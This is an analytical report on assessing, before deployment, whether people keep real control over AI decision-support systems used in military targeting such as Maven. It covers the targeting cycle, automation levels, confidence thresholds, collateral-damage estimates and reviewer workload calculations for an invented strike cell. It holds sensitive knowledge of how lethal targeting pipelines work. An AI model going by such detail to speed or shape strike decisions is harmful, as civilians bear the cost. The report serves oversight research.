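# Assessing human control over military AI decision-support systems before deployment

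## What decision-support systems do in the use of force, and what human control means

A military decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations for decisions they formally make. Current debates concern systems that use AI and bear on the use of force. These systems pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, suggest a weapon for each and draft plans of attack, and an officer then decides whether to strike. Assessing human control over such a system means finding out, before a military deploys it, whether that officer and the surrounding staff will determine what happens or only formally approve it.

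Decision-support software long predates machine learning. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe older programs that apply fixed rules, such as a formula for an aircraft's range given its fuel and speed. The same input always yields the same output, and a user can check the calculation by hand. A machine-learning system instead derives its rules from examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of software that labels an object a missile because it closely matches objects labelled "missile" in the training data. Nobody can redo that match by hand, and the user often cannot tell which features of the image produced it.

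The outputs differ in how much they influence a decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort them into description, prediction and recommendation. A box around a vehicle is a description, a forecast of where a column of vehicles will go next is a prediction, and a proposal to hit the column with artillery is a recommendation. The ICRC urges particular caution with predictions and recommendations. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role, when some uses weaken that role.

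### Where the software enters the targeting cycle

A strike comes late in the targeting cycle, a long sequence of decisions that runs from a commander's aims through finding and checking targets to the attack and the review of its results. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to explain NATO's six-phase version. Other forces divide the cycle differently. US Army brigades and divisions use four steps (decide, detect, deliver, assess), according to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*. The work is much the same. In practice, the phases overlap, and staffs return to earlier ones when the facts change.

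NATO's targeting cycle starts with objectives. A joint force commander turns political guidance into military tasks and sets limits, including on collateral damage. Blanchard and Bruun judge that using AI for this higher-level intent is so far more aspiration than reality, though wargaming software may indirectly shape a commander's aims.

Target development comes next, and the software does more in this phase than in any other. Analysts study how the parts of an enemy's air defences or fuel supply depend on each other, which can take months. They vet each candidate target by checking whether the intelligence is right and whether the target does what they think it does. They validate it against the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement. The land, air, sea and special-operations components then nominate targets for a joint list, a board discusses them, and the commander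 approves, suspends or rejects each one. A decision-support system can fuse the sensor data used in this work, detect objects in imagery, and rank candidates by priority. It can also flag a person whose daily movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

In NATO doctrine, people vet and validate a target before they nominate it. Decision-support software can propose a candidate first, leaving people to vet and validate it afterwards. In a cell that uses such software, a nomination is therefore any person, object or place that the system or an analyst proposes as a possible target. The reviewer is the person who checks the nomination before it goes to the officer who authorises the strike.

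In the third phase, planners choose the means. They calculate which weapon, and how many of it, will produce the intended effect on a target, which is called "weaponeering". They also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. Software has long helped with both tasks. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a newer tool, a Palantir application used by the US Air Force that can scan unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. Staff would find it very hard to review so much data manually at the speed of the cycle, so the tool may well reveal civilians whom planners would have missed. However, a scan that finds no mention of civilians is still weak evidence that none are there.

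The commander then gives final approval and assigns each target to a unit. At this stage, a system can propose courses of action and identify the unit best placed to carry them out. Doing this work manually is also dangerous. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes American air planners working through a 72-hour cycle with spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. A mismatch between two versions of a list can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on friendly forces.

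In the fifth phase, execution, the assigned unit repeats the earlier steps in finer detail, finds and tracks the target, and engages it. Software can keep the target's location current. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person has arrived at a given place. The last phase is damage assessment, and its results feed back into the commander's objectives. AI shortens this loop as well, so an error in the assessment can go straight into the next list of targets.

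Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. An assessment that covers only the officer at the moment of authorisation therefore misses most of the points where a system can affect the result.

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, apply throughout the targeting cycle. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack oblige those who plan and carry out a strike to do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. Staffs apply distinction when they validate and prioritise targets. The collateral damage estimate informs the proportionality judgement, and precautions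 affect both the choice of weapon and the mission plan. The ICRC holds that people must make these determinations themselves. They may use a system's output, and the law even obliges them to consider the information available from all sources, but relying on one output alone is unlikely to be enough. A program can estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill, but somebody has to be accountable for judging whether that number is excessive.

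### Inputs, processing and outputs: the Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System now combines many of these functions in one product. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage it had too few analysts to watch. Palantir is the main contractor. All US combatant commands use the system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In October 2026, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

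Maven Smart System takes in satellite images, drone video, radar signals, intercepted communications, intelligence reports and much else. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The number has since grown.

Processing starts with computer vision models, which are trained on imagery to find possible targets in live video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to confirm the labels. Large language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can have the system build lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile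 batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

When a user selects a detected target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or artillery units that could strike it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack from the same screen, and watch the effects through the sensor feeds. In the Army's version, once a person approves, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the system that controls the artillery. Klare reports that it can then go through damage reports and produce new target lists, all within minutes.

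Decision-support tools save analysts time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The time saved could go into scrutiny or into more targets. Published accounts of Maven mostly measure the second use, reporting far smaller staffs and far faster strikes.

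### Decision support, autonomous weapons and routine approval

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from a decision-support system by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguard is that person's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output.

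Some systems can either support an operator's decision to engage or engage a target themselves. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target by itself. The two modes use the same hardware with different settings, so an assessor can learn little from the product's label. Blanchard and Bruun suggest looking at the conditions of use, whether the software connects to a weapon, and who must authorise what.

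The line also blurs where no switch exists, because approval can become routine. According to the ICRC, a complex system merges several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single proposal. The user no longer weighs the identification, the weapon and the plan separately, and decides only whether to trust the system. Under time pressure, and with a system that is usually right, users come to approve proposals out of habit. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023 and argues that they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

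American officials reject the implication. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, and Ekelhof, writing well before the present systems, thought that a better picture of the battlefield might even give people more control. These claims are plausible, but neither Cooper's assurance about who makes the final decision nor CSIS's figures on speed and staffing show how many bad proposals people stopped.

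If reviewers approve a system's wrong target nominations at the same rate as its correct ones, the share of wrong targets among those approved will equal the share among those proposed, however many people sign. Their review may reduce the number of strikes, but it does not make the remaining ones more accurate. A check has value to the extent that reviewers reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones, and an assessor can measure this before deployment.

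The US military does not agree on whether Maven is a weapon. The Pentagon has long maintained that it is not, and Palantir's officials say that sending coordinates to a fighter jet with a click is different from releasing a munition. But when the journalist Katrina Manson asked General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, whether it was a weapons system, he answered "Oh, absolutely," according to a WIRED exchange relayed in Hvylya's *Absolutely a Weapons System*. Maven's classification affects which tests and reviews apply, but it does not establish whether the people using it are in control.

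It also helps to distinguish between military uses of AI. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates them into systems that process intelligence, systems that nominate targets, and AI inside weapons. A tool that transcribes intercepted calls and a tool that proposes whom to kill can run on similar models, but they leave very different amounts of work for the person who uses their output.

### A working test of control

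Diplomats and officers have offered "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" as standards. Ekelhof found no agreement on what such phrases mean, or on whether the thing to be controlled is the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A more usable definition comes from the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit published in January by a research group at the University of Southern Denmark. Its term is human agency, and it breaks this into three capacities:

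1. to understand a system's functions and effects in the relevant context, and reasonably foresee them;
2. to deliberate and decide on suitable action in good time;
3. to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

Human control can be taken to mean that a person understands the system, has time to use that understanding, and has the power to stop a strike. A person who lacks any one of these does not have control, which makes the test demanding and practical. Suppose a reviewer knows that the detector confuses water tankers with fuel trucks. If nominations arrive too fast for anyone to check for the difference, the reviewer can't use that knowledge. Even if there is time to check and the reviewer spots a water tanker, the strike goes ahead if the interface has no way to hold the nomination or the duty officer overrides every hold.

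Assessors can also gather different evidence for each capacity. They can ask users to predict what a system will do with unfamiliar cases, time decisions under a realistic workload, and have someone try to stop a strike during an exercise to see whether it stops.

The definition leaves two gaps. It sets no numerical thresholds for "reasonably", "suitable" or "timely", so whoever runs the assessment has to set a standard for the mission and defend it. It also describes a capacity, which a person may have without using. A well-trained reviewer with plenty of time can still approve recommendations without checking them properly, so an assessor has to observe what people do as well as list what they are able to do.

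### Why assess before deployment, and what to examine

Before a system is in use, other people make many of the choices that determine whether its users can control it, and reviewers cannot change these choices during a shift. Developers design the interface, including whether it shows the evidence behind a nomination or just a score. Commanders set the number of reviewers on a shift and the rank of the officer who must approve a strike. Someone also sets the score above which a detection becomes a nomination. Raising this threshold sends reviewers fewer false targets but makes the system miss more real ones, and reviewers never see the detections that fall below it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that even the general types of target may be chosen during design. The AutoPractices Project advises setting limits on a system's use early because this strengthens people's ability to make meaningful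 choices later.

An early assessment cannot foresee every problem, however. Machine-learning systems can fail in ways the ICRC calls "impossible to anticipate in testing", and an enemy will try to cause such failures through deception that makes the training data obsolete. Records also become outdated. US Central Command's preliminary assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, found that intelligence maps were out of date.

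The system itself also changes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) follows Maven's development with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where developers and soldiers built, tested and revised the software in 90-day cycles. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather shifted, and the developers reworked it. This is good practice, but it means that a finding from spring may no longer describe the software in use by autumn. Larger components can change too. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions until a contract dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and so required its vendors to remove the model. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. What users have learned about how one model fails may not apply to its replacement. Defense One reports that the Pentagon is also extending Maven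 into logistics, readiness and budgeting, which a test of its targeting functions would not have covered.

An assessment before deployment applies to a particular version of the system, used by a particular crew under stated conditions. It must examine six things: the division of tasks between people and software, the reviewers' workload, their reliance on the system's advice, the system's failure modes, the escalation risk, and the authority and ability to stop.

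In an invented example, a strike-planning cell works 12-hour shifts. In each shift, its decision-support system reduces 5,000 detections to 240 nominations. Six reviewers check the nominations before they go to the officer who authorises strikes, and a careful check of one nomination takes one reviewer 15 minutes. Twelve of the 240 nominations (5 percent) are wrong, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the rest. These figures are not estimates of any real unit's workload or error rate.

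For this invented cell the six subjects become questions that somebody can try to answer:

- Division of tasks: who decided that the other 4,760 detections needed no human look, and on what grounds?
- Workload: can six people give each nomination its 15 minutes, and what do they drop when the number rises?
- Reliance: how many of the 12 wrong nominations do they catch, and how many of the 228 correct ones do they throw out?
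- Failure modes: do the 12 errors have separate causes, or does one outdated map or one confused detector account for most of them?
- Escalation risk: could strikes at this pace widen the conflict when nobody in the chain of command intends it?
- Authority and ability to stop: if a reviewer finds an error after the officer has approved the strike, whom does the reviewer call, and can that person still halt it?

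## Dividing tasks between people and the system

A strike-planning cell usually hands only parts of a decision to software, such as the search through imagery or the order in which reviewers see candidate targets. An assessor can describe which parts the software handles by using a model from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

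In targeting, a drone camera that turns towards movement by itself automates acquisition. Software that labels the moving object a fuel truck automates analysis. Software that proposes hitting the truck with artillery automates part of the choice, and a link that sends the fire order to the gun automates part of the action.

The idea of degrees comes from a ten-level scale that Sheridan published with William Verplank in 1978. Near the bottom of the scale, software offers a person a set of options. Higher up, it picks one and acts unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts alone. Each of the four functions can have its own level, largely independent of the others. A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and still leave treatment to a doctor, who would then rely on the software's diagnosis. In the same way, an assurance that a human makes the final decision covers only one of the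 four functions, and software may still have done the searching, interpreted the results and drawn up the options.

### An allocation for the invented cell

The model becomes useful once an assessor applies it to each phase of the targeting cycle and also asks what information each person has and who can change the division of tasks. The table does this for the strike-planning cell. Both the cell and the table's entries are invented.

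| Phase | What the software does | What people do, and with what information | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Nothing | The commander sets aims and limits on civilian harm, using political guidance and staff advice | The commander |
| 2. Target development | Acquires and analyses: finds 5,000 objects, drops 4,760, ranks the other 240 | Six reviewers check nominations against an image, a map and a confidence score; they never see the dropped detections | The contractor sets the filter; reviewers can reject a nomination but cannot alter the filter |
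| 3. Choice of means | Analyses and recommends: estimates civilian deaths, proposes a weapon | A planner checks the weapon and sees the estimate as a single number | The planner can change the weapon; only a higher headquarters can change the estimation model |
| 4. Approval and assignment | Recommends: ranks the units that could strike, with the first preselected | The authorising officer judges proportionality and picks a unit, using the reviewer's note and the estimate | The officer can pick any listed unit; the contractor sets the ranking rule |
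| 5. Execution | Acquires and acts in part: updates the target's position, sends it to the unit | The unit's crew confirm the target on live video | The unit's commander |
| 6. Damage assessment | Analyses: compares images from before and after, suggests new nominations | An analyst confirms the result from imagery alone, without reports from the ground | The head of intelligence |

People have a role in every phase, but the last column of the table shows weaknesses in their control. In the second phase, the people who know most about the errors have no say over the setting that produces them. In the fourth, a contractor's ranking rule shapes the officer's options. In the sixth, an analyst who sees only imagery will miss deaths inside a building that is still standing.

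### The effect of automating choices

Giving software more of a task usually improves results while the software works and worsens them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014. The meta-analysis combined 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree counted as higher if software did more within a function or took over a later function.

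Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each study and calculated rank correlations. These run from −1, where more automation always went with a lower score, to +1, where it always went with a higher one. The average correlation for routine performance was 0.51, across 16 studies. For how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, it was −0.34, across nine studies. More automation also went with a somewhat lower workload (−0.24) and a poorer understanding of the situation (−0.29), though the individual studies disagreed on both.

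The most important result for targeting comes from six of the studies, which compared conditions on either side of the step from analysing information to choosing an action. Here the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with manual recovery fell to −0.90. The team's explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they choose an action themselves, but stop doing so when the system gives them a choice already made. On this evidence, a cell takes a bigger risk by adding ranked strike options to a display of detections than by improving the display.

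The figures measure how consistently the effect points in one direction and are a poor guide to its size. The −0.90 is based on at most six studies, and all but four of the 18 studies used students as participants. "Failure" in these studies meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to take over. By contrast, a targeting system that labels a school as a barracks keeps running, and nobody gets a signal to take over.

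*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment should have made the automation fail. Instead, a valve in the plant failed, while the software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few real operators, and that whether its findings apply to complex work is an open question. In an exchange with another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a complex system from general models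 of this kind.

Newer laboratory work also supports the effect, and its setup is closer to targeting because the software fails without warning. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close to each other (a conflict). For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students who had only the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster.

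*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment with a simulated weapon. In one condition, a computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots in that condition responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation, and the paper recommends that designers leave release to the pilot.

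None of these experiments involved a language model like the one in Maven. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, notes that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in bounded tasks, and nobody yet knows whether they persist, grow or change with generative AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which human–AI pairs did no better, on average, than the better partner alone, though it argues that researchers had paid too little attention to human learning. An assessor has good reason to suspect a loss of control where software starts to choose, but has to measure it with the crew and system being assessed.

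### Filters, thresholds and default rankings

The biggest task that moves from people to software in the invented cell is filtering detections. The software drops 4,760 of 5,000, about 95 percent, before anyone sees them. Many of these may be parked cars and shadows, but a detection that makes a poor target can still be valuable evidence. Suppose the detector picks up thirty people entering a building next to a truck. It correctly gives them low scores as targets, and the filter drops them. The reviewer then checks the truck without knowing about the people, and the officer weighs the harm to civilians without knowing about them either.

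People may not make up for what a filter leaves out. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined simulated air traffic control with both highlighting and automatic resolution. Participants were worse at noticing that the automatic resolution had failed when the highlighting had failed too, which suggests that they relied on the highlights to know where to look. In a targeting system, the boxes on the video and the list of nominations may come from the same detector, in which case one error will remove both cues.

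An assessor can check a filter by sampling what it removes. If analysts examine 300 of the cell's dropped detections, chosen at random, and find nothing that a reviewer needed to see, they can be about 95 percent confident that such items make up less than 1 percent of all dropped detections. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.) For the invented cell, that still allows up to 47 such items per shift. A commander can then decide explicitly whether to accept that number.

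The setting behind many filters is a confidence threshold, which looks technical but contains a judgement about the relative cost of two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a detection is a genuine target, *F* the cost of nominating a false one and *M* the cost of missing a real one. Nominating the detection has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and dropping it has an expected cost of *pM*. Nominating is therefore the better choice when

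*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A threshold of 0.5 implies that a false nomination and a missed target are equally bad, while a threshold of 0.9 implies that a false nomination is nine times worse. An engineer who picks 0.9 because it yields a manageable number of nominations has also picked that ratio, perhaps without noticing. A commander might want a much higher ratio in a town than in open desert. These ratios are correct only if the scores are true probabilities, which they often are not. The assessor should first check that detections scored at about 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

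The harm a false nomination does depends partly on whether somebody catches it. A developer may set a low threshold, believing that reviewers will remove the errors, while a commander assigns few reviewers, believing that the threshold has already removed them. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they leave nobody responsible for the errors.

Default rankings influence users more gently. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. One is freedom of choice, the degree to which a user can choose from all the possible courses of action. When a screen offers three artillery units with the first preselected, the officer can still pick the second or third. Waiting for another drone pass and not striking are also possible courses of action, but a program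 that matches weapons to targets will list neither unless somebody designs it to.

### Numbers and the proportionality judgement

Armed forces have sometimes based rules on the figure in a collateral damage estimate. The United States used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher-level approval. The value could be as low as zero and was reportedly thirty in some operations. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018.

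Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, presents the cut-off as one example of a long trend towards quantifying war, which AI now accelerates. Proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, but the two have no common unit, so the law relies on a reasonable commander to judge each case in good faith. She argues that a number can distort this judgement through anchoring, where the first figure people see pulls their later thinking towards it. A cut-off of thirty deaths was meant to send hard cases up the chain of command, but thirty can come to look like a normal number.

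Dorsey also objects that estimation models often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as the loss of a hospital's power supply, yet produce figures that look precise. AI can supply such figures quickly and for many more strikes. Commanders may then endorse calculations they cannot trace, and Dorsey warns that doing so at this speed and scale could increase civilian harm.

There is also a serious case for such tools, and Dorsey accepts that they can sometimes help prevent violations of the law. She cites a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, on using AI to reduce civilian harm. A commander without an estimate still has an expectation about how many people will die, but nobody can check it if it is unspoken. If it is written down, a legal adviser can question it before the strike and an investigator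 can compare it with the death toll afterwards. Whatever its psychological effect, a cut-off also sends the worst cases to a more senior officer. A scanning tool like Palantir's may also find a family that people would never have learned of, however carefully they deliberated.

Listing the estimate of deaths and the judgement of whether that number is excessive as separate tasks can settle much of this dispute. Software may well estimate deaths better than a tired planner. Training it on past strikes would not teach it which numbers are excessive, because the records show what commanders accepted, which may differ from what the law allowed. The officer still makes the judgement when a system reports "4 to 11 deaths, secondary explosions not included", but a system that reports "proportionate" has taken over that judgement, even if the officer still signs.

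Separate lines do not remove anchoring, but an assessor can test for it by giving two comparable groups of officers the same strike file, with an estimate of eight deaths. One group works under a cut-off of five and the other under a cut-off of twenty. The cut-off determines who must approve the strike and has no bearing on whether eight deaths would be excessive. If the second group calls the strike proportionate more often, the cut-off is influencing the legal judgement. Exercise records can also show an unusual number of estimates just below the cut-off, which is another symptom.

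### Integrators

The people who choose these thresholds, defaults and displays often work between the company that wrote the software and the officer who uses it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) draws attention to these people and calls them integrators. They may be project managers, systems engineers, interface designers, security experts or lawyers. Their work, which goes unnoticed when done well, includes explaining to developers how a command works, fitting the product into the command's existing data and procedures, teaching people to interpret the output, and planning for a shutdown.

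*Integrators at war* concerns decisions to go to war, and it argues from history and organisational theory without testing its claims. But targeting also needs integrators, because a command that buys a general product has to adapt it. In one of the paper's examples, an American military planning tool from 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the tool's richer but more complicated method. An integrator who grants such a request makes the software easier to use, but also decides which distinctions its users can no longer express. In a targeting system, users might lose the distinction between "military vehicle" and "vehicle seen near a military site".

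Integrators often lack the standing to defend their choices. Müller and colleagues warn that users are powerful people who can overrule an integrator or dismiss an outside consultant, so integrators may keep quiet about problems. They propose ten "pillars" of responsible integration, ranging from the first discussion of whether to use AI at all to emergency plans. One pillar is feedback that can show when the system was wrong. Such feedback is hard to get for a decision to start a war, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It is easier to get for targeting, because investigators can sometimes establish what a bomb hit.

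The assessor therefore needs to identify the individual integrators and interview them without their clients present. In the hypothetical cell, a contractor's engineer would know why the filter passes 240 detections rather than 400. If the contract ends at delivery, the cell loses access to that knowledge before the first shift.

### The record, and the problem of drift

The assessor's findings on the division of tasks belong in a written record that the commander who accepts the system also signs. It should contain:

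- the allocation table, with a named role for every human task and the information that person will have;
- every filter, threshold, default and cut-off, with its value, the reason for it, who set it and who may change it;
- the results of sampling what the filters remove;
- what each numerical estimate leaves out, and who makes the legal judgement that it informs;
- the software version, and the changes that would require a new examination.

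The last item should also cover changes outside the software. Boardman and McNeish call for a reassessment whenever a system becomes part of a larger one, because the combination can behave in ways that neither part did alone.

Such a record may describe the cell accurately only on the day somebody writes it. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and does not simply take work off their hands. A reviewer who no longer searches imagery supervises a queue instead, which is a different job with its own shortcuts. After a few busy weeks, the reviewer may only glance at the score instead of comparing the nomination with the video. This can happen without anyone ordering it, and the table would not show the change.

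The record of which tasks people do and which the system does should be written so that data can contradict it. If the record states that reviewers consult the video, assessors can check the interface log to see how often they open it. If it states that the officer chooses between units, assessors can check how often the officer takes the first one listed. A rate of 98 percent could mean that the software now makes the choice, or that its ranking is very good. To find out which, assessors can put a plainly unsuitable unit at the top of the list during an exercise and see whether the officer picks it.

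## Operator workload and the time available for each decision

When an interface log shows that reviewers have stopped opening the video behind a nomination, they may have grown careless or run out of time. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and time. It depends on the person as well as the task, since a nomination that takes an experienced analyst ten minutes may take a newcomer half an hour.

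### Four ways to measure workload

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. In the original version they also compare the items in pairs, and these 15 choices determine how much each item counts in the final score. The index is cheap and can reveal strain before errors appear. But people answer from memory, and a reviewer who skimmed 40 files may report a lighter load than one who read 20 properly. There is also no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe.

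A secondary task measures spare attention more directly. The assessor gives the reviewer a small extra job, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed presses suggest that the main job leaves little attention to spare. However, the extra job adds to the load, and some people neglect the main job to keep up with it. In a targeting cell, timing reviewers' replies to the routine messages they already receive is less intrusive.

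Assessors can calculate response times from the interface log, which already records when a nomination appeared, when somebody opened it and when they decided. The log does not record what the reviewer was doing in between. A reviewer who took nine minutes may have spent all of that time examining the nomination, or only one minute of it and the rest on a phone call.

An assessor can calculate utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work requires, before the review cell exists. But it does not reflect how hard the work is or how tired the reviewers are.

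A low reading on any of these measures can also be a bad sign, because people with too little to do stop paying attention. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour. Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, with a required input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. Several of the best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, so brief, regular returns of attention may be enough for some jobs. They are unlikely to be enough for reviewing nominations when a wrong one looks just like the twenty before it, because a reviewer who is briefly distracted could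 easily miss it.

### Utilisation in the invented cell

The calculation needs only three numbers:

utilisation = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of reviewers

The hypothetical strike-planning cell receives 240 nominations in a 12-hour shift, or 20 an hour. It has six reviewers, and a careful check takes 15 minutes, so utilisation is 20 × 0.25 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. Each reviewer spends ten hours of the shift on checks and has two left for meals, handovers and the authorising officer's questions.

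Queues can form even when the average workload is below 100 percent of capacity. Suppose nominations arrive at random and the length of a check varies widely around an average of 15 minutes. A standard queueing model (random arrivals, exponentially distributed service times) then predicts that about 59 percent of nominations will wait for a free reviewer, and that the average wait across all nominations will be nearly nine minutes. If one reviewer calls in sick, the other five are at exactly 100 percent, and the cell has no spare time to clear a backlog.

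At 40 nominations an hour, utilisation is 167 percent. Six reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each check can check 24 nominations an hour, so they get through 288 of the shift's 480 and leave 192 unchecked. To check all 480, they would have to cut each check to nine minutes and take no breaks. They would probably drop the slow steps first, such as looking up what a building was used for last year, even though one of those steps may be the one that catches an error.

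Short surges also cause long delays. Two hours of arrivals at 40 an hour leave 32 nominations waiting. Once arrivals fall back to 20 an hour, the cell can clear only four nominations an hour from the backlog, so it needs eight more hours to catch up. Utilisation averaged over the whole shift would be about 97 percent, and a planner who looked only at that figure would conclude that the cell had just enough people.

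The review time in the formula has to come from careful work without time pressure. Using times from the log of a busy shift can give a badly misleading answer. If reviewers facing 40 nominations an hour skim each one in three minutes, the formula gives a utilisation of 33 percent, and the cell appears to be overstaffed.

The same calculation applies to the authorising officer. If reviewers pass nearly everything, a single officer in the invented cell receives up to 20 files an hour, which leaves as little as three minutes for each, including the proportionality judgement. Hiring more reviewers reduces that time further unless they also reject more files.

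### Experiments with several urgent tasks at once

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports an experiment on a task close to targeting. The 42 participants, all US Navy personnel, redirected simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets while handling other tasks. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Participants controlling 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time, and noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

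By that standard, the invented cell is already overloaded at its normal pace. Six reviewers could handle about 17 nominations an hour, and 20 an hour would require eight reviewers, since seven would still be at 71 percent. But the 70 percent figure is a rule of thumb from one kind of work, redirecting missiles in flight, where decisions are quick and have a deadline. Checking a nomination involves longer reading and may tolerate a higher or lower load. The assessor should treat the figure as a reason to test a cell, and set the limit from that cell's own results.

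Simple capacity estimates also tend to be too high because they leave out the time people spend finding their place again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, modelled how many drones one operator could manage. Once they included the time drones spent waiting for attention, the estimate fell by up to 67 percent, and the largest cause was operators losing track of the situation. Even when the software handled routine matters and the operator handled only exceptions, the estimate fell by 36 percent. A reviewer who leaves a half-read file to answer an urgent query loses time in a similar way, and the 15 minutes in the formula may not include that time.

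### How many people work with Maven

The most quoted staffing figure for the Maven Smart System comes from Probasco's study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Probasco relied on interviews, observation of one exercise and public documents, and does not specify which aspects of performance matched or how many wrong targets either group let through.

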